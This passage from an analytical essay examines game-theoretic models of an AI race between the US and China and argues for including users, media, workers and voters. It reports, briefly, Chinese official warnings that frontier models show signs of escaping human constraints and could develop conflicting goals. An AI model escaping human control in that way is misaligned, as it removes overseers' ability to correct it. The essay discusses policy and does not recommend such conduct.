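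These rulings make replacing people more expensive but don't forbid it. Compensation for an unlawful dismissal is normally two months' pay for each year of service, so someone who had worked for five years would get ten months' pay. If an AI system did the job for a quarter of the salary, the employer would save nine months' pay a year and recover the compensation in a little over 13 months.

Copyright owners have also won small sums. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and told the company to block such images. The court refused to make the company remove Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model itself. In a separate Ultraman case, courts in Hangzhou awarded 30,000 yuan against a platform where users shared customised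 models. These awards are far smaller than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and they give developers little reason to change how they train.

The government has its own reasons to worry about jobs, and in its AI+ plan it tells officials to assess the risk AI poses to employment and to favour uses that create work. If officials enforce this, it could slow AI adoption in factories and offices, but it's less likely to slow laboratory research, which employs few of the workers at risk.

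### What surveys find and censorship hides

Chinese people seem more positive about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of American ones thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, although the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies for AI in workplaces, policing and war. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

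| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulating AI | Among the highest of the seven | Among the highest of the seven |
| Safety or innovation | Leaning towards safety, but not statistically significant | Safety |
| Government or company control | Government | Government |
| National or international rules | National | No clear preference |

The Chinese result on safety narrowly missed statistical significance. If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and the usual limit is 5 per cent. The survey therefore doesn't show that Chinese people are indifferent to safety, but it does suggest that adding public opinion to a two-country model would push the American government towards caution more than the Chinese one. The survey had no question on whether companies should slow the development of superintelligence.

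Chinese respondents may also give answers they consider safe. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Other respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so they did not have to reveal their view on any one statement. Estimated support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent. Questions about AI are less dangerous than questions about the party, but preferring government control and national rules is still the politically safe answer.

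Protests are even harder to measure. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of officials online but removed posts that might lead people to gather. Someone reading Chinese social media would therefore see more complaints than attempts to organise. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that kept the best-known public record of Chinese strikes, closed in 2025. The government also stopped publishing youth unemployment figures in August 2023, after the rate had passed 21 per cent, and resumed months later with a method that left out students.

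Censorship also narrows the debate about AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 Chinese media reports on four Western essays. The reports generally summarised the dangers credibly, but often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the party's control of AI. Chinese readers could therefore learn why superintelligence might be dangerous without reading about whether their own government should have it.

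### Warnings about loss of control in late 2026

Official Chinese statements on AI risk were mixed in the autumn of 2026. In September, after Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI companies, China dismissed what it called "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Yet *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers described. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that an official safety framework warned that AI might start to accelerate its own progress.

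On 3 November the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China's cabinet had already announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a national AI law.

The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance), wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

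The essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It argues that AI should stay under human control and that companies should have room to experiment, and it criticises countries that restrict technology exports in the name of security. It recommends that governments build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health, which would be much easier than a limit on training runs.

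jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) (What practical challenges does global AI governance face?) repeated the passage on 27 November, so its wording was probably no accident. The essay also compares AI to a fast horse that people must learn to control. Xi had used the same image in July, when he said AI should run both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). The essay therefore looks more like a stronger version of the leadership's position than a challenge to it.

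The warning does seem to have come partly from outside the government. In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence; Peng and Zeng, 2026) had discussed the subject in the party's main newspaper. Zeng Yi is a researcher who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. His article doesn't prove that he influenced *Qiushi*, but it shows that a scholar could raise the issue in an official publication ten months earlier.

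Some Chinese companies, meanwhile, were trying to make AI improve itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The party journal's essay and Zhipu's goal can both be sincere if the journal and the company have different aims, but an analyst who treats China as one actor has to decide which of them reveals the country's real intentions.

### When the state acts as one

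The single-actor view is more realistic on national security. In 1962 the party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to coordinate work on nuclear weapons across ministries and the army, and China tested a bomb two years later. The government can also override AI companies. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told the largest ones to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China, although several had planned to order tens of thousands.

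*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that nominally independent Chinese regulators quickly fall into line when the party's priorities change. It also cites a report that called enforcement of AI rules "selective and uneven". Central leaders may therefore be able to impose a decision but not ensure that officials keep applying it.

Even security policy involves some bargaining. In 2017 Xi took charge of a new commission to bring military and civilian industry closer together. Lim found that the army, the planning agency and the body that supervises state-owned companies still appeared to have different goals, though he thought it too early to judge the results. A scholar interviewed in CKGSB's *A Political Give and Take* goes further and argues that lobbying and even defiance influence Chinese foreign and security policy.

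A divided state can also race. The two companies in the first example could be two Chinese cities competing for AI developers. If one city enforces a costly safety check and the other waives it, developers move to the second, so both have a reason to waive it. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, which suggests intense competition among developers. Central leaders who wanted a slower pace would have to restrain that competition.

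Treating China as one player does little harm in a model of a crisis, such as an American bid for overwhelming military power through AI. A few leaders would decide how to respond, and they command the armed forces. It is more misleading in a model of whether an agreement would hold. Suppose China's leaders sincerely accept a cap on training runs that data centres in ten provinces have to obey. If each province has a 95 per cent chance of enforcing the cap, independently of the others, the chance that all ten enforce it is about 60 per cent. An American inspector who found a violation in one province might wrongly conclude that China's leaders had lied.

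The simplification also hides why Chinese developers might keep racing after an American slowdown. American restraint could persuade Beijing to let them slow down if they race mainly because their government fears the United States. But if they are competing mainly with each other, they would carry on until Beijing stopped them, even if its leaders wanted to match the American restraint.

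## What changes when users, media or voters become players

A model that divides a country into ministries, provinces and companies may still give no choices to the people who use AI or lose work to it. Several recent models let these people make choices. Three come from a circle of researchers that includes The Anh Han, whose earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe developers used a fixed probability in place of customers' reactions.

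### Users who watch the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers build it safely or unsafely, and regulators enforce the rules or avoid the expense of doing so. As in Han's earlier race model, members of each population tend to copy peers who are doing better.

In their main numerical example, the user of a safe system gains 4. The developer also gains 4 from each adoption, and so does the regulator, whose funding grows with the use of AI. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish an unsafe developer, who loses 1.5. An unsafe system gives the user only a fraction ε of the normal benefit, and ε is negative if the system does more harm than good. If users always adopt, the payoffs to the user, the developer and the regulator,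 in that order, are:

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 4 |
| **Developer unsafe** | 4ε, 2.5, 3 | 4ε, 4, 4 |

The regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Without enforcement, the developer skips safety. Users then adopt the unsafe system if it still does them some good, and refuse it if it harms them. A heavier penalty for developers would change nothing, because no regulator would impose it.

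Alalawi and colleagues first try a government reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. This works only temporarily, because once developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return.

In the next version of the model, users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce now gets nothing, while one that does gets 3.5 from a safe developer's sale. Under enforcement, the developer gets 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe, so safe, regulated and widely used AI becomes stable. Not every user has to apply this condition. Even if the rest refuse AI altogether, regulators do better by enforcing once an eighth of users apply it and developers are safe. If all regulators enforce, developers do better by being safe once a third of users apply it.

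This result depends on a low enforcement cost. If enforcing costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even when everyone adopts, so it doesn't enforce, and the discerning users go without AI. They may then be worse off than careless users, because even an unsafe system would have been worth something to them (0.8 if ε is 0.2, for example).

For users to influence the regulator, it also has to lose money when people stop using AI. An agency with a fixed budget would be lax and save the 0.5 whatever users did, unless voters or ministers punished it. The game includes neither voters nor ministers.

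In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), AI language models played the three roles. They trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicts, and making trust conditional tended to make developers and regulators behave worse. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, also behaved differently from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence about people. It is still a reason to test the original result on human players before relying on it.

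### Commentators who can investigate

Discerning users need someone to tell them what developers and regulators are doing. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, who advise users whether to adopt a system. A commentator can pay to investigate and always be right, or save the money and guess. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

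w × (g + l) > i,

where w is the chance that a guess is wrong, g the reputation a commentator gains from correct advice, l the reputation it loses from wrong advice, and i the cost of investigating.

Suppose g is 4, l is 2 and i is 1. If guesses are wrong half the time, the left-hand side is 3 and commentators investigate. If guesses are wrong only one time in ten, it is 0.6 and they don't, even though the rare mistake may be the dangerous one. They also don't investigate if guesses are wrong half the time but only a quarter of users follow the advice, because the left-hand side is then 0.75.

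It also matters whom commentators investigate. The payoffs from the previous game illustrate the difference:

| What commentators do | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate developers | 3.5 | 0 |
| Investigate regulators, who are enforcing | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Guess, and are wrong half the time, with no enforcement | 1.5 | 2 |

When commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe systems, so developers have a reason to be safe even if regulators do nothing. Balabanova and colleagues call this a form of "soft" regulation, which could be useful where governments haven't regulated AI. When commentators investigate regulators, users learn only whether someone is enforcing the rules, and safety still depends on the penalty.

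Laws that protect whistleblowers could make investigations cheaper. But bad publicity reduces a developer's sales only if it is selling the system. A company that kept its most advanced AI for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would have no sales of that system to lose.

### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer many times and can pay to check what it is doing. Some always adopt the system, some never do, and some check every time and stop using it if it proves unsafe. The paper defines trust as checking less often. For example, a user might check the first three of ten rounds and then have a one-in-ten chance of checking each remaining round, which would cost on average 37 per cent as much as checking every time.

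Suppose sales to each user are worth 4 a round to a developer for ten rounds, safety costs 0.5 a round, and there is no penalty for being unsafe. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round from each user. An unsafe developer earns 4 a round from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first round, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.4 a round from that user. Safety is more profitable if more than about 14 per cent of users check and the rest always adopt.

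Checking whether an AI system is safe takes effort, and users who don't check still get the safe product. Users therefore have a reason to stop checking, and once too few check, developers profit from cutting corners again. A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes that incentive. But a penalty can't help much if nobody uses AI, because a safe developer would then pay for safety and sell nothing. Easy checking lets wary users try a system and leave quickly if it is bad.

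Bashir and colleagues find that safe AI in wide use needs both a large enough penalty and checking that users have the resources to do at least occasionally. Otherwise users either adopt unsafe AI or refuse it. Users have more choices in this model than in the 2024 game, but the regulator has none because the penalty is fixed.

In all three games, users' only power is to refuse a product. They can't vote out a lax government, strike or sue. Someone who refuses AI also gets a payoff of exactly zero, although a lost job, a noisy data centre or a catastrophe can hurt people who never use it. Each encounter involves only one developer, so users can't switch to a safer rival and the developer faces no competition. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies.

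### Workers who revolt and voters who want a share

Economists have modelled stronger forms of pressure, though mostly over jobs rather than safety. In Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, firms decide how much work to automate, and workers decide whether to join a revolt. The revolt succeeds if enough of them join, but no worker knows exactly how many that is. A worker joins if

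P × b − c > w,

where P is the chance of success, b the benefit of having taken part in a successful revolt, c the cost of taking part and w the wage the worker would otherwise earn.

With b = 10, c = 1 and w = 4, a worker joins only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. Suppose automation cuts the wage, w, to 2 and raises b to 12, because there is more capital income to seize. The worker then joins if the chance of success is above 25 per cent.

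Each firm ignores the effect of its own automation on the risk of revolt, so firms together automate more than capital owners as a group would like. A private agreement might not prevent this. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that harm one another by automating, and finds that each would gain by automating more even if negotiation cost nothing. Firms also can't verify how much their rivals have automated.

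In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a state that represents capital owners can respond in three ways. It can limit automation, pay for public services that workers would lose by revolting, or repress them. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while keeping workers content becomes more expensive as automation spreads. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, the state eventually chooses repression and allows more automation than it would risk without repression. If the country starts as a democracy, capital owners become more willing to support a coup as their capital grows.

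Acemoglu and colleagues predict more automation because the state can spend money to reduce the risk of revolt. If they had treated that risk as a fixed cost of automation, they would have predicted restraint. As examples of how states have responded, they note that American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, while the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines.

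Elections don't always restrain automation. In *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025), parties compete for votes by promising to limit automation and share out its gains. If automation is only slightly productive, the winning policy limits it enough to protect skilled workers, including the typical voter, and gives nothing to the less skilled workers who lose their jobs. If automation is highly productive, the winning policy automates as much as possible and distributes the whole surplus. Most workers then expect to earn more than their old wage, though all of them could lose their jobs.

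*Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) models households whose views of automation depend on how much of their income comes from wages and how much from capital. In the model, when wealth is more concentrated than wages, a system of one person, one vote produces less automation than a competitive market would. If votes were proportional to wealth, the country might automate too much. Whether voters slow AI therefore depends partly on whether they expect a share of the profits.

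### A domestic cost in the two-country race

None of these models combines domestic pressure with a race between countries. A small change to the game by Abraham and colleagues can illustrate what the combination might look like, though this extension is not a result from their paper.

As before, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a rival that accelerates, and c is the shared disaster cost. Now let a government also lose k at home if it accelerates, perhaps through lost votes or strikes. If the rival holds back, accelerating pays when

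(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c + k.

If the rival accelerates, it pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k.

As in the original game, the disaster cost cancels out once the rival accelerates, but k, the cost the government bears at home, does not. With the other numbers fixed, only k can make restraint the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

Let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1. The left-hand side of both conditions is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. A government's payoffs are:

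| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 3.4 |
| **Accelerate** | 6.6 − k | 5 − k |

The result depends on how large k is and which governments face it.

| Domestic cost k | What the governments do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in both countries | Both accelerate (a prisoner's dilemma) | 5 each |
| 0.7 in both | Each does best to match the other (a coordination game) | 6 each if both hold back, 4.3 each if both accelerate |
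| 2 in both | Both hold back, whatever they expect of the other | 6 each |
| 2 in one, 0 in the other | The first holds back and the other accelerates | 3.4 and 6.6 |

Strong pressure in both countries ends the race without a treaty. Strong pressure in only one country gives the other the lead, and the disaster risk remains. The government that holds back gets a payoff of 3.4, less than the 5 it would get if neither government faced pressure. Weak pressure can also do harm. If k is 0.7 and distrust keeps both governments racing, each gets 4.3 instead of 5.

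But pressure doesn't have to be equally strong in both countries. Suppose k is 2 in the United States and 0.7 in China. The American government holds back whatever China does. Knowing this, the Chinese government expects a payoff of 6 from holding back and 5.9 from accelerating, so it holds back too. Any Chinese k above 0.6 would be enough.

If the disaster cost were 2 instead of 1, China would match American restraint without domestic pressure, because it would get 6 by matching and 5.6 by racing alone. A country under pressure therefore loses the lead if its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, but the pressure can end the race if the rival would rather match restraint. For this to work, the rival must be able to see that the pressure is real and likely to last.

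A state may pause without a domestic cost if its restraint alone reduces the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where this is so, a large enough fear of disaster can make a state pause even if its rival races.

### Who decides to impose the cost

The domestic cost is still a parameter, because nobody in the example chooses it. A modeller could add an earlier stage in which a group in each country decides whether to campaign. Suppose a campaign costs the group 1 and raises its own government's k from 0 to 2. Each group loses 3 if either country accelerates, because it fears a disaster. It also gains 1 if its country takes the lead and loses 1 if its country falls behind. The groups' payoffs, with the first group's number first, are:

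| | Group 2 campaigns | Group 2 stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 campaigns** | −1, −1 | −5, −2 |
| **Group 1 stays quiet** | −2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Each group wants to campaign if the other does and to stay quiet if it doesn't. The governments' coordination problem has passed to the campaigners, who need to be confident that people abroad, whom they may never have met, will campaign too. If each group valued its country's lead at 3 instead of 1, it would stay quiet whatever the other did, and the campaigners would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

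People with local grievances face a simpler choice. Suppose a group doesn't care who leads, but its payoff falls by 3 if its own country accelerates, because of lost jobs or new data centres. Campaigning lowers its payoff by 1 but prevents the loss of 3, whatever happens abroad. Such a group may restrain its government more dependably than people who fear a global disaster, but it may also restrain only that country.

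The government can respond by compensating the local group. Avoiding the domestic cost is worth 1.6 to the government if the rival is racing, since it can accelerate and get 5 instead of 3.4. If the rival is holding back, avoiding the cost is worth only 0.6. If the local group would lose 2 from acceleration instead of 3, it would end its campaign in return for at least 1 in compensation. The government would offer that much if the rival were racing, but not if the rival were holding back. Foreign competition can therefore weaken domestic restraint even if the public's objections stay the same, because it increases the compensation a government will offer to overcome them.

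A government or company could also spend money on persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its preferred policy and can pay to shift public support. AI could make such persuasion cheaper.

Workers may also campaign more when machines can do their jobs. *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation* (Balcázar, 2025) models firms and workers who divide their resources between production and politics. In the model, automation reduces what workers give up by spending time on politics. Firms, however, start with more resources and still devote more to political influence. Real groups also have to persuade their members to contribute to a campaign, a problem that a model leaves out when it treats each group as one player.

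## The case for modelling only labs and states, and the replies

Each group a modeller adds brings more payoffs to estimate and more assumptions to defend. Some theorists think a model limited to laboratories and states is better, and not only because it is easier to solve.

### Simplicity

The classic argument for unrealistic models comes from the economist Milton Friedman (1953), who wrote that no theory's assumptions can be completely realistic, so economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts. In his best-known example, a physicist can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves equations, although the player doesn't. On this view, it doesn't matter that a state isn't really a single decision-maker, as long as it behaves like one.

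Kenneth Waltz applied similar thinking to countries in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He knew that companies and campaigners influence events, but he treated states as unitary actors that want to survive. No government stands above them, so each has to keep up with its rivals or risk its independence. That pressure makes very different countries behave alike, and a theorist can explain much of what they do without studying their internal politics. An AI modeller could similarly argue that a democracy and a dictatorship will both race if losing is dangerous enough. A simpler model is also easier to follow, as Roussel and colleagues point out.

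Friedman's test compares a model's predictions with outcomes, but nobody has yet seen a race to superintelligence end. Until someone does, modellers have to rely on their assumptions being roughly right. They also can't know that leaving voters out is harmless until they have tried including them. In the two-country example with a domestic cost, a large enough cost in both countries changed the outcome from a race to mutual restraint.

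Waltz claimed less for his theory than some people who borrow from it do. He wanted to explain patterns that recur over centuries, such as weaker states joining forces against a strong one, and he accepted that the theory could explain only some of what a particular government did. In his earlier book *Foreign Policy and Democratic Politics* (1967), he examined domestic politics in Britain and the United States to explain how each made its foreign policy. Whether Washington would accept a cap on AI training is also a question about one government's policy, so Waltz's own practice is a reason to look at Congress and voters.

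### Public opinion inside the payoffs

A defender of two-state models can also say that these models already include the public. Governments lose votes, taxes and cooperation when they do things people hate, and a state's payoffs can reflect those losses. Roussel and colleagues, for example, use polls as evidence about C, the cost that states attach to losing control of AI. They also describe how alarm led to policy. After experts issued public warnings in 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

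But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Transformer recounts. Americans were still worried about AI, but the government's priorities changed because another party had won an election in which AI was a minor issue. C therefore depends on who holds office as well as on what the public fears.

Sometimes no single set of payoffs can represent a country, even if its government obeys the majority. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups with these preferences:

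| Voters' main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing to China | Race | Slow down | Ban |
| Unsafe products | Slow down | Ban | Race |
| Superintelligence | Ban | Race | Slow down |

The voters in the last row think that slowing down would give China the lead without removing the danger. Two-thirds of the country prefers racing to slowing down, two-thirds prefers slowing down to a ban, and two-thirds prefers a ban to racing. The majority's preferences are circular, a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The country's choice depends on which options reach a vote, so whoever controls the agenda has great power. A modeller who gives "the United States" a single ranking of the three options has assumed the outcome.

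Treating the public as part of the payoffs works better over short periods, when the same government stays in office and has only a few options.

### Few companies can build frontier AI

Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one race between about five companies and another between two superpowers. He writes in the abstract that nobody meaningfully regulates either race, so "the only constraints are financial and physical". He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, whom no regulator could restrain. If he is right, a model needs only the companies, the two governments, and limits on money, chips and electricity.

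The body of Ferguson's paper gives a longer list of constraints than the abstract, and the ninth is a growing public backlash, including opposition to data centres. Residents can drop their opposition in return for concessions, so a blocked data centre differs from a physical shortage, such as a shortage of gallium. Treating it as a physical shortage would reconcile the list with the abstract but ignore this difference.

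Other constraints on the list also depend on people's choices. Ferguson counts the elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, which makes them few enough to organise and hard to replace. He also asks what would justify investing $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return would be $900 billion of profit a year, which he says would require revenue of about $2.7 trillion. That is roughly $340 a year for every person on Earth. The companies can earn that much only if a large part of the world's population, or their employers, choose to buy what they sell.

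The argument from concentration shows that few people can build frontier AI, but not that few can stop it, which may require only a planning vote or a court order. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of technology companies, credits local activists with pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. Neither country has a laboratory that a race model would include. The pauses were too small to affect the race much, though, so defenders of models limited to labs and states can reasonably ask for evidence that many such obstacles would together have a substantial effect.

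### Speed and secrecy

The public may also have power that it can't use in time. Amadori and colleagues explain that some people expect the last stage of an AI race to be very fast because, once AI systems can do most AI research, better systems will produce still better ones sooner. A small lead could then become impossible to close. A developer with a three-month lead is about 19 per cent ahead if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month.

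Legislatures don't speed up to match AI development. California took about nine months in 2025 to pass a fairly modest safety law. The United States holds no regular national election between November 2026 and November 2028, so if the decisive research happens in 2027, voters will have no chance to remove anyone over it before it's done. Secrecy, as in *AI 2027*, makes this worse because people can't object to a system they don't know about.

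This is probably the best of the defences, but it applies only once progress becomes that fast. Suppose a race has a slow stage lasting several years and a fast stage lasting one. The public can influence only the slow stage, but that stage determines how many data centres exist when the fast stage begins, whether employees can legally report a danger, and whether an official already has the power to halt a training run. A two-player model of the fast stage takes all of these as given, so it is not evidence that public pressure is useless during the slow stage.

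Speed also affects outsiders unequally. A new law takes months, but a regulator that already has the power to act can issue an order in a day, as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT. Employees working on a secret project know about it before the public does. They may lose their leverage once AI can do their jobs, so it matters whether they act before then.

### Opinion that follows leaders

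Even if the public has time to act, it may only repeat what politicians have told it. The political scientist John Zaller made the best-known case for this view in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that people hear arguments from politicians, journalists and experts, reject those that clash with their values, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. Those who follow politics closely hear more of the arguments and are better at recognising which side each comes from.

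Zaller's theory explains a pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders supported the war, support was highest among the most politically attentive people, both liberal and conservative. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives had not. If opinion on AI follows this pattern, a modeller can leave out the public and focus on the leaders whose arguments it hears.

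American opinion on AI fits a simple version of the theory badly. Trump's administration has championed fast AI development, but Ferguson cites a poll in which 60 per cent of Trump's voters were worried about the speed and almost 80 per cent wanted more regulation. Zaller could reply that these voters also hear from other leaders. Steve Bannon campaigns against the AI companies, the Republican senator Josh Hawley has said that AI works against the working man, and Pope Leo XIV warned about it in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. The poll results don't refute Zaller's theory, but they do show that the public doesn't simply follow the government, as a two-state model needs it to. If opinion follows leaders such as Bannon and the Pope, a better model might include them.

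A related complaint is that public opinion is too vague to guide policy. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht points out that politicians can satisfy a demand for "AI regulation" with rules that do little for safety. He thinks most support for regulation comes from worries about jobs, the environment and technology companies, not from fear of losing control of AI. Ferguson's doubt is instead that Americans are reacting to harms that haven't happened yet and may never happen, a reaction he calls either paranoia or prescience.

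A public with vague opinions is much better at stopping a policy than at designing one. Leicht himself credits popular support for regulation with helping to defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. This fits Gilens and Page's finding that the American system favours the status quo. A modeller could still include such a public as a player that can veto proposals but can't make them.

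### The dangers of a mass movement

Leicht's main argument is that AI safety campaigners should not build a mass movement. AI changes quickly, so the most useful policy changes too. For example, he says a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable central demand by 2025. Experts can change their minds, but members of a movement may see a new demand as a betrayal.

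He adds that a movement for AI safety would have no visible measure of success, because nobody can observe the risk of human extinction falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even do harm, such as persuading companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement.

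He also thinks organised campaigns can make genuine public feeling less convincing. Suppose a senator believes there is an even chance that voters widely oppose a bill. A flood of letters has an 80 per cent chance of arriving if they do, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. Receiving the flood raises the senator's estimate of widespread opposition from 50 to 80 per cent. But if everyone knows that a well-funded group has a 50 per cent chance of producing such a flood whatever voters think, the same letters raise the estimate to only 60 per cent.

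Violence is a further danger. *AI populism's warning shots* reports that an Indiana councilman, Ron Gibson, woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" after he approved a data center in his district. Leicht fears that people would blame moderate campaigners for what radicals do, especially if the same donors funded both groups.

Nuclear power is the usual example of public fear producing bad policy. Ferguson notes that its share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022, and partly blames political overreaction to a few accidents. He argues that the accidents did negligible harm compared with burning fossil fuels. But costs mattered too, as the fall in American reactor orders before Three Mile Island shows.

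Advocates of public campaigning reply that avoiding it won't keep the issue calm. According to *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, the populist movement is happening regardless, so experts and grassroots activists should work together to steer it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary people's worries are closer to those of experts than the experts realise. Fear of losing one's job, for example, is related to the fear that people will gradually lose power to AI.

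The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Leicht recommends narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as artists concerned with copyright. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who study superintelligence. So far, opposition to AI looks more like the separate groups Leicht recommends than the broad movement he feared. His warning about manufactured support applies less to the data centre referendums of November 2026, in which officials counted votes, than to 5,000 letters sent to a legislator, who may wonder who paid for them.

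The dispute over strategy gives modellers no reason to leave the public out, whichever side is right. If a movement can polarise Congress or produce a harmful law, it can change the outcome of a race, so people who fear those effects also need a model that includes the public.

### "We must beat China"

Critics of two-player models also charge that companies use the race with China to argue against regulation at home. A company that tells voters any new rule would help China is asking them to accept a race model in which domestic groups have no legitimate role.

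The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) says opponents of regulation have invoked an American–Chinese arms race since the mid-2010s, using it against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. Transformer's investigation traces the same argument through a series of disputes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from building data centres to loosening copyright.

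Legislators have adopted the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and that several senators then made the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a later hearing at which a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on government reviews of new AI models, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. Ferguson reports that he signed a weaker version on 2 June.

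The argument doesn't always succeed. The Senate refused to override state AI laws in 2025 despite years of warnings about China. When the argument does succeed, its effect is hard to measure, because companies that warn about China also lobby and make donations. Newsom had several reasons to veto SB 1047, including the effect on California's economy.

AI Now thinks companies that once used the China argument mainly to avoid rules now also use it to obtain public investment, subsidies and faster permits. AI Now warns that this could make the companies too strategically important for the government to let them fail.

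### Whether the race story is false

The claim that the race story serves its promoters is different from the claim that it is false, and each needs its own evidence.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that has put most of its money into energy companies, chips and data centres.

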